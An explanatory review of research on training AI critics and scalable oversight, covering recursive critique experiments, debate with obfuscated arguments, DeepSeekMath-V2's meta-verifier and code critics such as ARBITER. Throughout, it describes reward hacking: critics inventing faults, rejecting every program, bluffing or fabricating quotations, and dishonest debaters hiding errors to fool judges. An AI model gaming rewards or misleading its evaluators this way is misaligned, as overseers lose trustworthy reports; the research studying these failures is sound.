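In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to solve maths problems and criticise its own work after every step. Each critique contains a short reason and a score, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The critic's reward is 1 if its score for the final answer is right, much like the first stage of Critique-RL. The paper discusses reward hacking in an appendix, and its main results show no collapse like those Wang and colleagues encountered.

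A model that writes both the answer and the verdict could cheat in a way that a separate critic can't, by giving obviously wrong answers and then correctly judging them wrong. Xu and colleagues made this harder by letting the verdict reward change only how the model writes its critiques, not how it writes its solutions. The critiques could still have led the model to write later steps that were easy to judge. But it solved 48.4% of problems when it wrote critiques and 48.5% when it left them out, so the critiques apparently didn't make its solutions worse, though they didn't improve them either.

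About 29% of the trained model's answers in the critique test were wrong, so a critic that approved every answer would have been right about 71% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore reported the results for correct and wrong answers separately. With the verdict reward, the critic flagged 42.6% of wrong answers, up from 21.2% without it, and accepted 89.8% of correct answers, down from 95.7%. This is an improvement, though the critic still approved more than half of the wrong answers.

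These checks cover the critic's scores but not its reasons. For individual steps, the team compared the critic's ones and zeros with labels from GPT-5-mini. The critic flagged 57.3% of the wrong steps, up from 31.6%, but the result would have been the same if its reason for flagging each one had been mistaken. The paper prints some sensible explanations but doesn't measure how often the critic's explanations are true, which would reveal invented or empty criticism.

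The experiment was also small, using one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one random seed and only maths problems. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, repeated comments appeared only late in training, under a reward that depended on the text of the critique. A reward for a single digit doesn't encourage the critic to write more comments or repeat them, so the lack of flooding here is no evidence that a likeness reward wouldn't cause it.

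## Can people judge a critique of a critique?

A critique can earn a good score under any of these rewards and still be wrong or incomplete. One remedy is to have a second critic review the critique and have the rater judge that review instead. If the review is also too hard to judge, a third critic can review it. This works only if the rater's task gets easier at each step. Even then, a second critic can catch a false claim more easily than an omission.

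### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed the general scheme and called it recursive reward modelling. Developers train an assistant on a task that people can evaluate without help, use it to help people evaluate another assistant that is learning a harder task, and then repeat the process. For example, without help, someone training a model to write fantasy novels would have to read every draft in full. Other assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These jobs are narrower than writing a novel, so people could train those assistants first.

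The scheme assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. At every level, helping with the evaluation also has to be simpler than the task being evaluated. For critics, this means judging a critique has to be easier than writing one, and judging a critique of a critique has to be easier still.

Leike and colleagues note that checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one, because a yes-or-no answer takes no effort to write down but checking it may mean solving the whole problem. They argue that the assumption that checking is easier holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. A critique that reports no bugs falls under the exception because it amounts to a bare "yes, this code is fine".

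They also left open whether one assistant's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next, or whether training could dampen them.

### People judging people

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier at each level. (A different Wen led the 2024 study of persuasive wrong answers.) They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. They used five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Four sets came from Chinese exams in English, maths, Chinese and civil-service reasoning, and the fifth contained visual puzzles. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each level.

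At the first level, a participant answered the question and explained their answer. At the second level, another participant read two such answers, criticised them and chose an answer, which could differ from both. At the third level, a participant read the two answers and two critiques of them, then chose an answer. Every level therefore produced an answer that the team could mark. The table gives the accuracy and the average time spent at each level.

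| Questions | Answering alone | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Best vote for equal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% (18.4 min) | 58.1% (17.0 min) | 60.9% (15.8 min) | 60.8% |
| Maths | 66.3% (14.6 min) | 82.5% (14.6 min) | 90.6% (15.5 min) | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% (17.8 min) | 78.7% (13.9 min) | 84.4% (10.3 min) | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% (16.7 min) | 75.0% (16.0 min) | 79.7% (15.0 min) | 78.1% |
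| Civil service | 69.7% (16.3 min) | 84.4% (15.5 min) | 85.9% (12.6 min) | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level on all five sets, and participants usually took less time. The team added one more level for English and maths, and accuracy rose again, to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in maths. Participants also became more confident.

The times cover only the last person's work. For an English question, two answers, two critiques and a final judgement took about 87 minutes in total. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the final judgement with two majority votes that took about the same amount of work, one among several people's answers and one among several people's critiques. The last column gives the better vote. Judging critiques beat it by 4 points in maths, by less than 2 points on three other sets, and not at all in Chinese. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so even the lead in maths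 is less than three questions. The extra level beat the best equal-effort vote by only about 4 points in English and 3 in maths.

The other control was a vote among all the answers the last person had already seen. People judging critiques beat this vote by 3 to 9 points, so they did more than count opinions. But they also had more to read than people at the levels below, so their higher accuracy shows only that the earlier answers and critiques were useful, not that critiques are easier to judge than answers.

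### People judging AI

The team then had people judge text from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The questions were harder, and the models answered them better than the participants did. The model wrote the answers and all the earlier critiques, and a person judged only the last layer.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
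|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did much better with the model's text than alone, but most of that gain came from seeing its answers. Extra levels of critique helped less reliably than they had with human critics. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four settings, and in the fourth it had fallen one level earlier. These changes are small enough to be due to chance. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants judging the 7B model's English were slightly more confident at the last level even though they were less accurate.

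Wen and colleagues write that people were consistently more accurate than the AI text they were judging, but their table shows two exceptions out of twelve, both in English. They report no voting controls for this experiment. They also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which removed cases where every answer and critique might share the same mistake.

### AI judging AI

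When models filled every role, critiques rarely improved on the original answers. The team separately analysed questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of its ten attempts but in fewer than 70% of them. On hard maths problems of this kind, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% when answering to 35.9% at the highest level of critique. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because selecting questions with low-scoring answers makes any later attempt look better.

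Accuracy depended on whether the critic had a right answer to choose from. When one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, the Qwen critic chose correctly 55.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and the higher levels did no better. Google's Gemma 2 9B corrected two wrong answers 13.6% of the time, but at the highest level it corrected two wrong inputs only 2.7% of the time. These models are small and old, and current ones would surely do better. Still, the result shows how a mistake can pass through every level when all the outputs below contain it.

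These experiments didn't train any critic to win approval. The people were told to reason clearly, and the models were only prompted. A critic trained on ratings might learn to write critiques that convince whoever evaluates them at the next level, as the debate critics learned to do with their judges. The results therefore show how well recursive critique works in the easier case, when every critic is trying to help.

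### A claim about line 12

A second critic can make the rater's work easier. For example, suppose line 12 of a program squares a number n and stores the result in a 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. The first critic claims that if n is large, the result will be too big to fit, causing an overflow. To check this, a rater would have to find out how large n can get, perhaps by reading the whole program.

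The second critic replies that line 4 rejects any n above 1,000, so the result can't exceed a million. The rater now needs to check only line 4. If the reply is true, the bug as claimed was hallucinated.

A third critic could object that line 4 lets negative numbers through, and that −50,000 squared is 2.5 billion. The rater can settle this too by reading line 4. The original warning was right after all, though for a different reason. Each new critique replaces a hard question with a more specific one.

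Reviews like these could also discourage padding if the first critic lost reward whenever a reply refuted one of its claims. But as with the penalty proposed for the debate critics, the first critic could lose reward for a correct claim if the reply was false but convincing. A developer could also have a meta-verifier check the claims.

### The bug that nobody mentions

Now suppose line 20 deletes a file the program still needs, and the first critique doesn't mention it. Everything in the critique may be true, so the second critic has no claim to refute. To find the omission, it has to search the code afresh, which was the first critic's job. The critique may make this harder by drawing attention to line 12.

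If the second critic does find the bug, it can report that line 20 deletes the file too early. This turns the first critique's omission into an ordinary claim that the rater can check quickly. The second critic helped by searching the code itself, and reading the first critique contributed little.

A second critic helps less when it misses the same bugs as the first. If each misses 40% of serious bugs and their misses are independent, they will both miss only 16%. If they are copies of the same model, they may both miss the same 40%. Training both on ratings from the same people could also make their misses overlap more.

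Leike and colleagues compare recursion to a logical formula, which helps explain the difference between claims and omissions:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

For code, this means that some program x gives the right output for every input y. A coding model proposes x, and the critic looks for a y that makes it fail. The rater only has to check φ(x, y), whether the program works on that input. One failing input is enough to prove the program wrong. But if the critic proposes none, the rater learns only that this critic didn't find or didn't report one. If a second critic also proposes none, the rater still doesn't know whether the program is correct.

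In principle, a later critic can expose a false or exaggerated claim if it can point to a short check that refutes the claim. To catch a bug that an earlier critique left out, a later critic must find the bug independently and have a reason to report it.

Leike and colleagues warn of a version of this problem. They say people have to divide up an evaluation exhaustively, because training can push any neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest having one assistant list the aspects to check and another point out what the list leaves out. For code, the list might include arithmetic, file handling and permissions. A rater can notice a missing aspect more easily than a bug the critic missed. But a critic can still check a listed aspect carelessly, and the rater can't tell that from the list.

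### A flaw that no short check finds

Recursion can also fail when the critic has made a claim. Suppose line 4 doesn't limit n, and the second critic dismisses the overflow by saying that none of the 300 calls to this function passes a number above 1,000. The first critic may know this is false, perhaps because the program has already crashed from an overflow, but not know which of the 300 calls is responsible. The rater could check several calls and find nothing wrong.

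An obfuscated argument contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* (2020), after having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build such an argument. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error.

A debater can build such an argument mechanically. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it can't imply something false, and if A is false, the first assertion is wrong. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way, giving four assertions, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 assertions is false, so checking one at random has about a 0.1% chance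 of finding it.

Distrusting long arguments doesn't solve this, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right. In both cases, the judge hears one debater say there is probably a flaw somewhere and the other deny it, and finds nearly every step correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few.

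### Replies to the objection

One reader of the post suggested that each debater write out the full argument in advance, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported sentence. This would work only for arguments short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of an argument that people can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own version is short.

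Another reader proposed that the honest debater argue that the opponent's whole approach is suspicious. But an expert's suspicion may rest on experience. A programmer may feel that relying on 300 separate callers is risky without being able to prove to a rater that this particular program is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a more formal reply by changing who has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

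In the overflow example, the estimator might give each of the 300 calls a 99% chance of being safe. If the calls are independent, the chance that all are safe is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A prover that can't locate the faulty call can't reliably identify a wrong probability, so the estimator can defeat the argument without finding the bug.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average with computing effort comparable to the prover's. The cost is that some correct arguments lose too. Even if all 300 calls are safe, an honest prover gains little by showing that one of them deserves 100% instead of 99%. The prover needs a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A programmer could provide one by adding a limit on line 4, or by writing enough overlapping tests that no single test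 is decisive. (An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by redefining stability.)

The method has not yet worked in training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it on questions about long passages, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the smallest prover hardly changed during training. In one debate printed in the paper, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave them all probabilities near 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. They argue that model size isn't the whole explanation, but they also list small models and limited computing power among their limitations. Their result shows that the method is hard to get started, but they didn't test obfuscated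 arguments, so it's still unknown whether the method would stop obfuscation.

### When a weaker judge reads a critique

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested a setup closer to ordinary code review. One model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. It trained none of the models, and critics were free to agree, so the critics had no incentive to attack correct solutions.

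For comparison, the solver argued for its solution without a critic. The team scored the judge by averaging two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what it had been told.

| Critic and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
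|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points. The changes in the last two pairings could be due to chance.

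In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge still checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. The two conditions always occurred together, so these five pairings can't show which matters more. Both would matter for human raters, who might also check less when they have a capable critic's critique to read.

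The critic and the solver could also answer each other in rebuttals, which come close to critiques of critiques. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. One independent critique provided nearly all the benefit, so a developer with a limited budget might do better to pay for a stronger critic than for another round of replies. Under training, however, a rebuttal did help DeepMind's weakened judge, whose critic had learned to bluff.

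In June, the team added maths problems in a rewritten account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* In it, the weakest pair scored 0.575 with rebuttals and 0.625 without them. The gpt-oss pair scored 0.746 with a critic and rebuttals, and 0.682 when the solver argued alone. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read only the solution, so the critic may only have offset the harm from the solver's arguments.

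The June account also raises doubts about how independently the judges were checking. On one measure of accuracy, the larger Qwen judge scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop, but the team suspects that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. The earlier finding that this judge checked 98% of the time came only from correct verdicts, so it provides little evidence about cases where the critic misled the judge.

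When the critics were wrong, they had usually approved a wrong solution instead of inventing an objection to a correct one. The judge then had no false claim to refute and had to find the mistake on its own.

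## A trained checker for the critic: DeepSeekMath-V2

In the recursive-critique experiments, nobody trained the first critic on what the second one wrote. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek did so in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of mathematical proofs, then trained a meta-verifier to score its critiques and made that score part of the critic's reward. Inventing a fault therefore lowers the critic's reward. The meta-verifier doesn't look for faults that the critic missed, so DeepSeek relied on repeated sampling to find those.

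### Right score, wrong reasons

DeepSeek calls its critic a verifier. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds in the proof, and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap gets 0. The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs on the same scale.

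The first version of the reward was

format × (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A critic that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

This formula does not depend on the faults the critic describes. Shao and colleagues point out that the critic can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in critics rewarded only for choosing the better of two answers. These critics often chose correctly for bad reasons.

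### Scoring the critiques

The team then asked experts to score the critiques, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. Under the published rules, a critique gets 0 if all the faults it reports are wrong, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are right or it reports none. A score of 1 drops to 0.5 if the critique is inaccurately worded or its score for the proof doesn't fit the faults it describes. A reported fault counts as right only if it exists and the critique analyses it accurately. The rules also require checking that the proof contains the steps the critique attributes to it, which should expose invented quotations like those of DeepMind's debate critic.

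The meta-verifier learned from these expert scores by reinforcement learning. It read the problem, the proof and the critique, listed what was wrong with the critique, and scored it. Its reward was higher the closer its score came to the expert's. The team then continued to train the critic with a new reward:

format × (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's score

The terms are multiplied, so the critic's reward is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows both rewards for three possible critiques of a proof that an expert scored 0, assuming that the format is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

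| Critique | Score for the proof | First reward | Meta-verifier's score | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real fault | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses the fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new reward closes the loophole in the second row. In the third row, the critic loses its reward only because an expert had already scored the proof. The meta-verifier gives the critique in that row full marks because its instructions are to accept any critique that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors.

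### What the new reward encourages

These rules discourage padding, but they also give the critic little reason to be thorough. Suppose a proof has several fatal errors and the critic is certain of one. Reporting only that error earns a score of 1 from the meta-verifier. If the critic adds a second fault that is 90% likely to be real, the score stays at 1 when the fault is real and falls to 0.5 when it isn't, for an average of 0.95. Adding the second fault can lower the reward but never raise it, so the safest critique names only one fault that is certain and justifies the proof's score. Wang and colleagues' likeness reward had the same drawback, which matters more for code than for proofs.

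A critic may also predict that a proof is bad without finding the error. Under the published rules, giving a score of 0 without reporting a fault would earn 0.5 if the proof really is worth 0, because the score doesn't match the critique. Inventing a fault earns more than that on average if the meta-verifier accepts it more than half the time. The protection against invented faults is therefore limited by how well the meta-verifier recognises them.

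*ScalePRM* (2025), which trains models to check each step of a solution, includes a prompt for a second model to check both whether the first model missed errors and whether it reported false ones. This task is broader and harder than the one DeepSeek gave its meta-verifier.

### From 0.85 to 0.96

After the team added the meta-verifier to the reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, and the critic scored the proofs as accurately as before. The gain therefore didn't come from approving more flawed proofs. It could have come from reporting fewer faults in each flawed proof, but Shao and colleagues don't say how many faults the critic reported.

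The average also includes critiques that reported no faults, most of which would pass automatically. If half of the critiques reported no faults and all of those scored 1, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. The true split is unknown, but critiques that reported faults probably improved by more than the overall average did.

A bigger problem is that the meta-verifier both supplied the training reward and measured the result. Its score should rise with training whether the critic became more truthful or merely learned what the meta-verifier accepts. In the terms of Gao and colleagues' experiment, 0.96 is a proxy score with no gold score to compare it with. The team already had experts scoring critiques, and a few hundred new expert scores for the retrained critic would have largely settled whether it had become more truthful, but the paper reports none.

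The team also trained the improved critic on both sets of expert scores, which produced one model that could act as both critic and meta-verifier. If that model wrongly believes that a theorem applies only to continuous functions, it may criticise a proof for not showing continuity. It may then confirm its own criticism as the meta-verifier, in which case neither score would reveal the mistake.

DeepSeek next trained a model to write proofs and critique its own work. When the team had simply prompted a proof-writing model to do both, it tended to claim success even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The critic therefore scored both parts, and apart from the format check, the reward was

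0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × self-critique's reward

A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly rates it as worthless gets a reward of 0.24. If it rates the proof as perfect instead, it gets 0 when the critic detects the flaw and the full reward of 1 when the critic misses it.

Human experts marked the final system's best attempts and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The system would have been unlikely to do this well if its critic usually accepted bad proofs. The results are therefore some outside evidence that the critic's scores were right, but weaker evidence that it described the faults truthfully.

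### Many critiques in place of an expert

As the proofs got better, their mistakes became harder for experts to find. The team first gave the experts several machine-written critiques of each proof as a guide. It then automated the labelling with this procedure:

1. Write n independent critiques of the proof.
2. Run m meta-verifications of each critique that reports a fault, and count the critique as valid if a majority confirm its findings.
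3. Take the critiques that gave the proof the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, use that score as the label.
4. If no critique has a confirmed fault, label the proof 1. Discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks, but give no figures for this or for n, m and k.

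Suppose one critique has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault. If eight critiques are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

If the team instead took a majority vote of the eight critiques, it would reject the proof only about 6% of the time, because the critiques that found the fault would usually be outvoted. The procedure uses majority votes only to confirm a reported fault, which should be easier than finding it.

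If we also assume that k is 2 and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, the procedure would label this proof correctly about 74% of the time. About 20% of the time, only one critique would find the fault, and the team would discard the proof or send it to an expert. In the remaining 6%, the flawed proof would get a perfect label.

The meta-verifications also keep repeated sampling from producing too many false alarms. If each critique has a 5% chance of inventing a fault in a correct proof, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight critiques will. If the majority vote confirms only a tenth of these invented faults, the chance that any is confirmed drops to about 4%.

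The 94% depends on the critiques being independent, and eight critiques from one model may not be. Suppose the model always misses half of the faults and finds each of the others 60% of the time. Its average is still 30%, but eight tries find only about 50% of the faults, and 800 tries would do no better. When the critiques miss a fault, the procedure labels the flawed proof 1. In the next round of training, a critic that finds the fault and scores the proof 0 gets no reward, so the blind spot can become harder to remove.

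### How independent are eight tries?

A later system offers a rough test of this. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for university-level proofs and tested it on 94 held-out proofs that experts had labelled. With one pass, it rejected 77.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 81.4% of the correct ones. When the team ran eight passes and accepted a proof only if every pass accepted it, the critic rejected 85.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 79.4% of the correct ones.

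A single pass missed 23 of every 100 flawed proofs, and the other seven passes caught only 8 of those. If the passes had been independent and every flawed proof equally hard, the eight together would have rejected more than 99.99% of the flawed proofs, but only 19% of the correct proofs would have survived all eight. Neither happened, so the passes must mostly have repeated one another's verdicts.

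Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, also rejected a proof as soon as any check found an error. They report that this method's results kept improving as they added checks, while majority voting barely helped. Their best method checks the whole proof first, then splits it in half and checks each part, and can split the parts again. On 300 proofs of olympiad problems, up to seven such checks raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 86%. Concentrating on a different passage each time may help the model find errors that it would miss again if it reread the whole proof.

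The team then read a sample of proofs that experts had labelled correct but a model had rejected. In 8 of 10 rejections, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had identified a critical error that the human annotators had missed. Of 20 rejections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, 18 were nonsense. Rejecting a proof because of one complaint is therefore reasonable with a strong critic, but a weak one needs something like DeepSeek's confirmation step.

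The overlooked errors also reveal a weakness in DeepSeek's reward. If an expert misses a fatal error and scores a proof 1, a critic that finds the error and scores the proof 0 gets no reward, however accurate its critique. Repeated checking also takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek checked each candidate proof 64 times for the hardest problems, and Huang and colleagues estimate that solving one olympiad problem this way can take at least thousands of model calls.

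### Does checking the reasons improve the verdicts?

Kong and colleagues also tested how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Experts described the errors in the flawed proofs among 888 examples. A meta-verifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then compared each model's critique with the expert's description and checked how many of the errors the critique covered. The expert's description made this fairly easy, and the meta-verifier agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, by contrast, was told to ignore errors that a critique missed.

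Counting only rejections with sound reasons lowered the share of flawed proofs that models rejected by an average of 12.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had reasons that failed the comparison. A reward based only on scores would give those rejections the same credit as ones with sound reasons.

The team then trained two critics, rewarding one only for its verdict and the other with the meta-verifier's score. The second rejected 72.1% of flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted slightly more of the correct ones. At DeepSeek, by contrast, using a meta-verifier had not made verdicts more accurate. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier had expert descriptions to consult and their test had only 94 proofs. They also report only verdicts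 for this comparison, so it doesn't show that the second critic's reasons were more accurate.

*CAPE* (2025) presents a method for making models follow written specifications. The method uses DeepSeek's three-part reward and also discards reported issues that its meta-verifier flags as doubtful. *CAPE* reports that the share of invented issues fell from 19% to 4%. The reliability of this figure, like that of DeepSeek's 0.96, depends on who or what decided that an issue was invented.

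In *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the critic judges whether an image matches a description. The team warns that a critic can learn to exploit any model that scores its explanations. They therefore tried having the critic draw a box around the faulty part of the image, and used a simple rule to score how much the box overlapped with a known correct one. Critics trained this way judged images about as well as critics trained to write explanations that another model scored (66.1% against 66.2% for one model, and 67.1% against 67.0% for the other).

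Zhang and colleagues also found that combining the rewards for verdict and explanation on each example barely improved the accuracy of the verdicts. As in DeepSeek's formula, a wrong verdict cancels the reward for the explanation, so a critic that is often wrong gets little training in explanation. Training the two skills on separate examples worked better.

### Checking critics of code

*ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a code critic to predict whether a program will pass and, if not, how it will fail, for example with a syntax error or by running out of time. The correct answer comes from running the program, so there is no meta-verifier to fool. But a critic can correctly predict how a program will fail and still be wrong about the cause, for example by blaming the wrong loop when a program runs out of time.

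*CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) checks the claimed cause more directly, by changing the code. If a critic says that a function fails to check for a missing value, adding that check should make the complaint invalid, while editing an unrelated function should leave it valid. The team trained a scoring model to respond to the first kind of change and ignore the second. Given a faulty program and its repaired version, the model identified the faulty one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system filters a reviewer's comments without retraining the reviewer, so it can remove false alarms but can't help the reviewer find more bugs.

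The closest match in code to DeepSeek's experiment is ARBITER, a critic that Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained in *Beyond the Verdict* to judge solutions to programming competition problems. It can write and run its own tests before giving a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it finds a possible bug, a small program that generates an input meant to make the solution fail.

The team first tried rewarding only the verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the critic could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it went from running tools 4.9 times per program to less than once. DeepSeek had foreseen this fault in a reward based on scores, and here it developed during training.

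In the final version, correctly rejecting a program earns only 0.05. Supplying a legal test input brings the total to 0.20, an input that breaks the program adds 0.75, and naming the right type of failure adds another 0.05, for a total of 1. Correctly accepting a program also earns 1. The critic gets a bonus if it finds a legal input that breaks a program that had passed the official tests, whereas DeepSeek's critic would lose its reward for contradicting an expert who had missed an error.

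Training raised the share of wrong programs that ARBITER could break from 40.6% to 62.7%. On a separate set of correct and incorrect programs, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Programs and official tests determined these results, so they are firmer evidence of improvement than scores from a meta-verifier that was used to train the critic.

The reward doesn't check whether the written diagnosis is true, so the team had three competitive programmers read 400 diagnoses. The test inputs worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. An input that breaks the program is therefore good but imperfect evidence that the diagnosis is right. Some correct diagnoses came without a working input and would earn little, so this reward shares RLAC's bias against bugs that are hard to demonstrate. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that identified a real bug,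 82% located its cause and 54% suggested a fix. When other models revised their programs, the diagnoses generally helped them more than the test inputs did.

ARBITER can still approve a program without any evidence. Accepting every program in its training set would earn an average reward of 0.15, compared with about 0.04 for rejecting every program without a test. Deng and colleagues tried deducting 0.5 points whenever the critic accepted a wrong program. On the harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the critic recognised only 62.9% of the correct programs, down from 76.7%. They left the penalty out of the final version.
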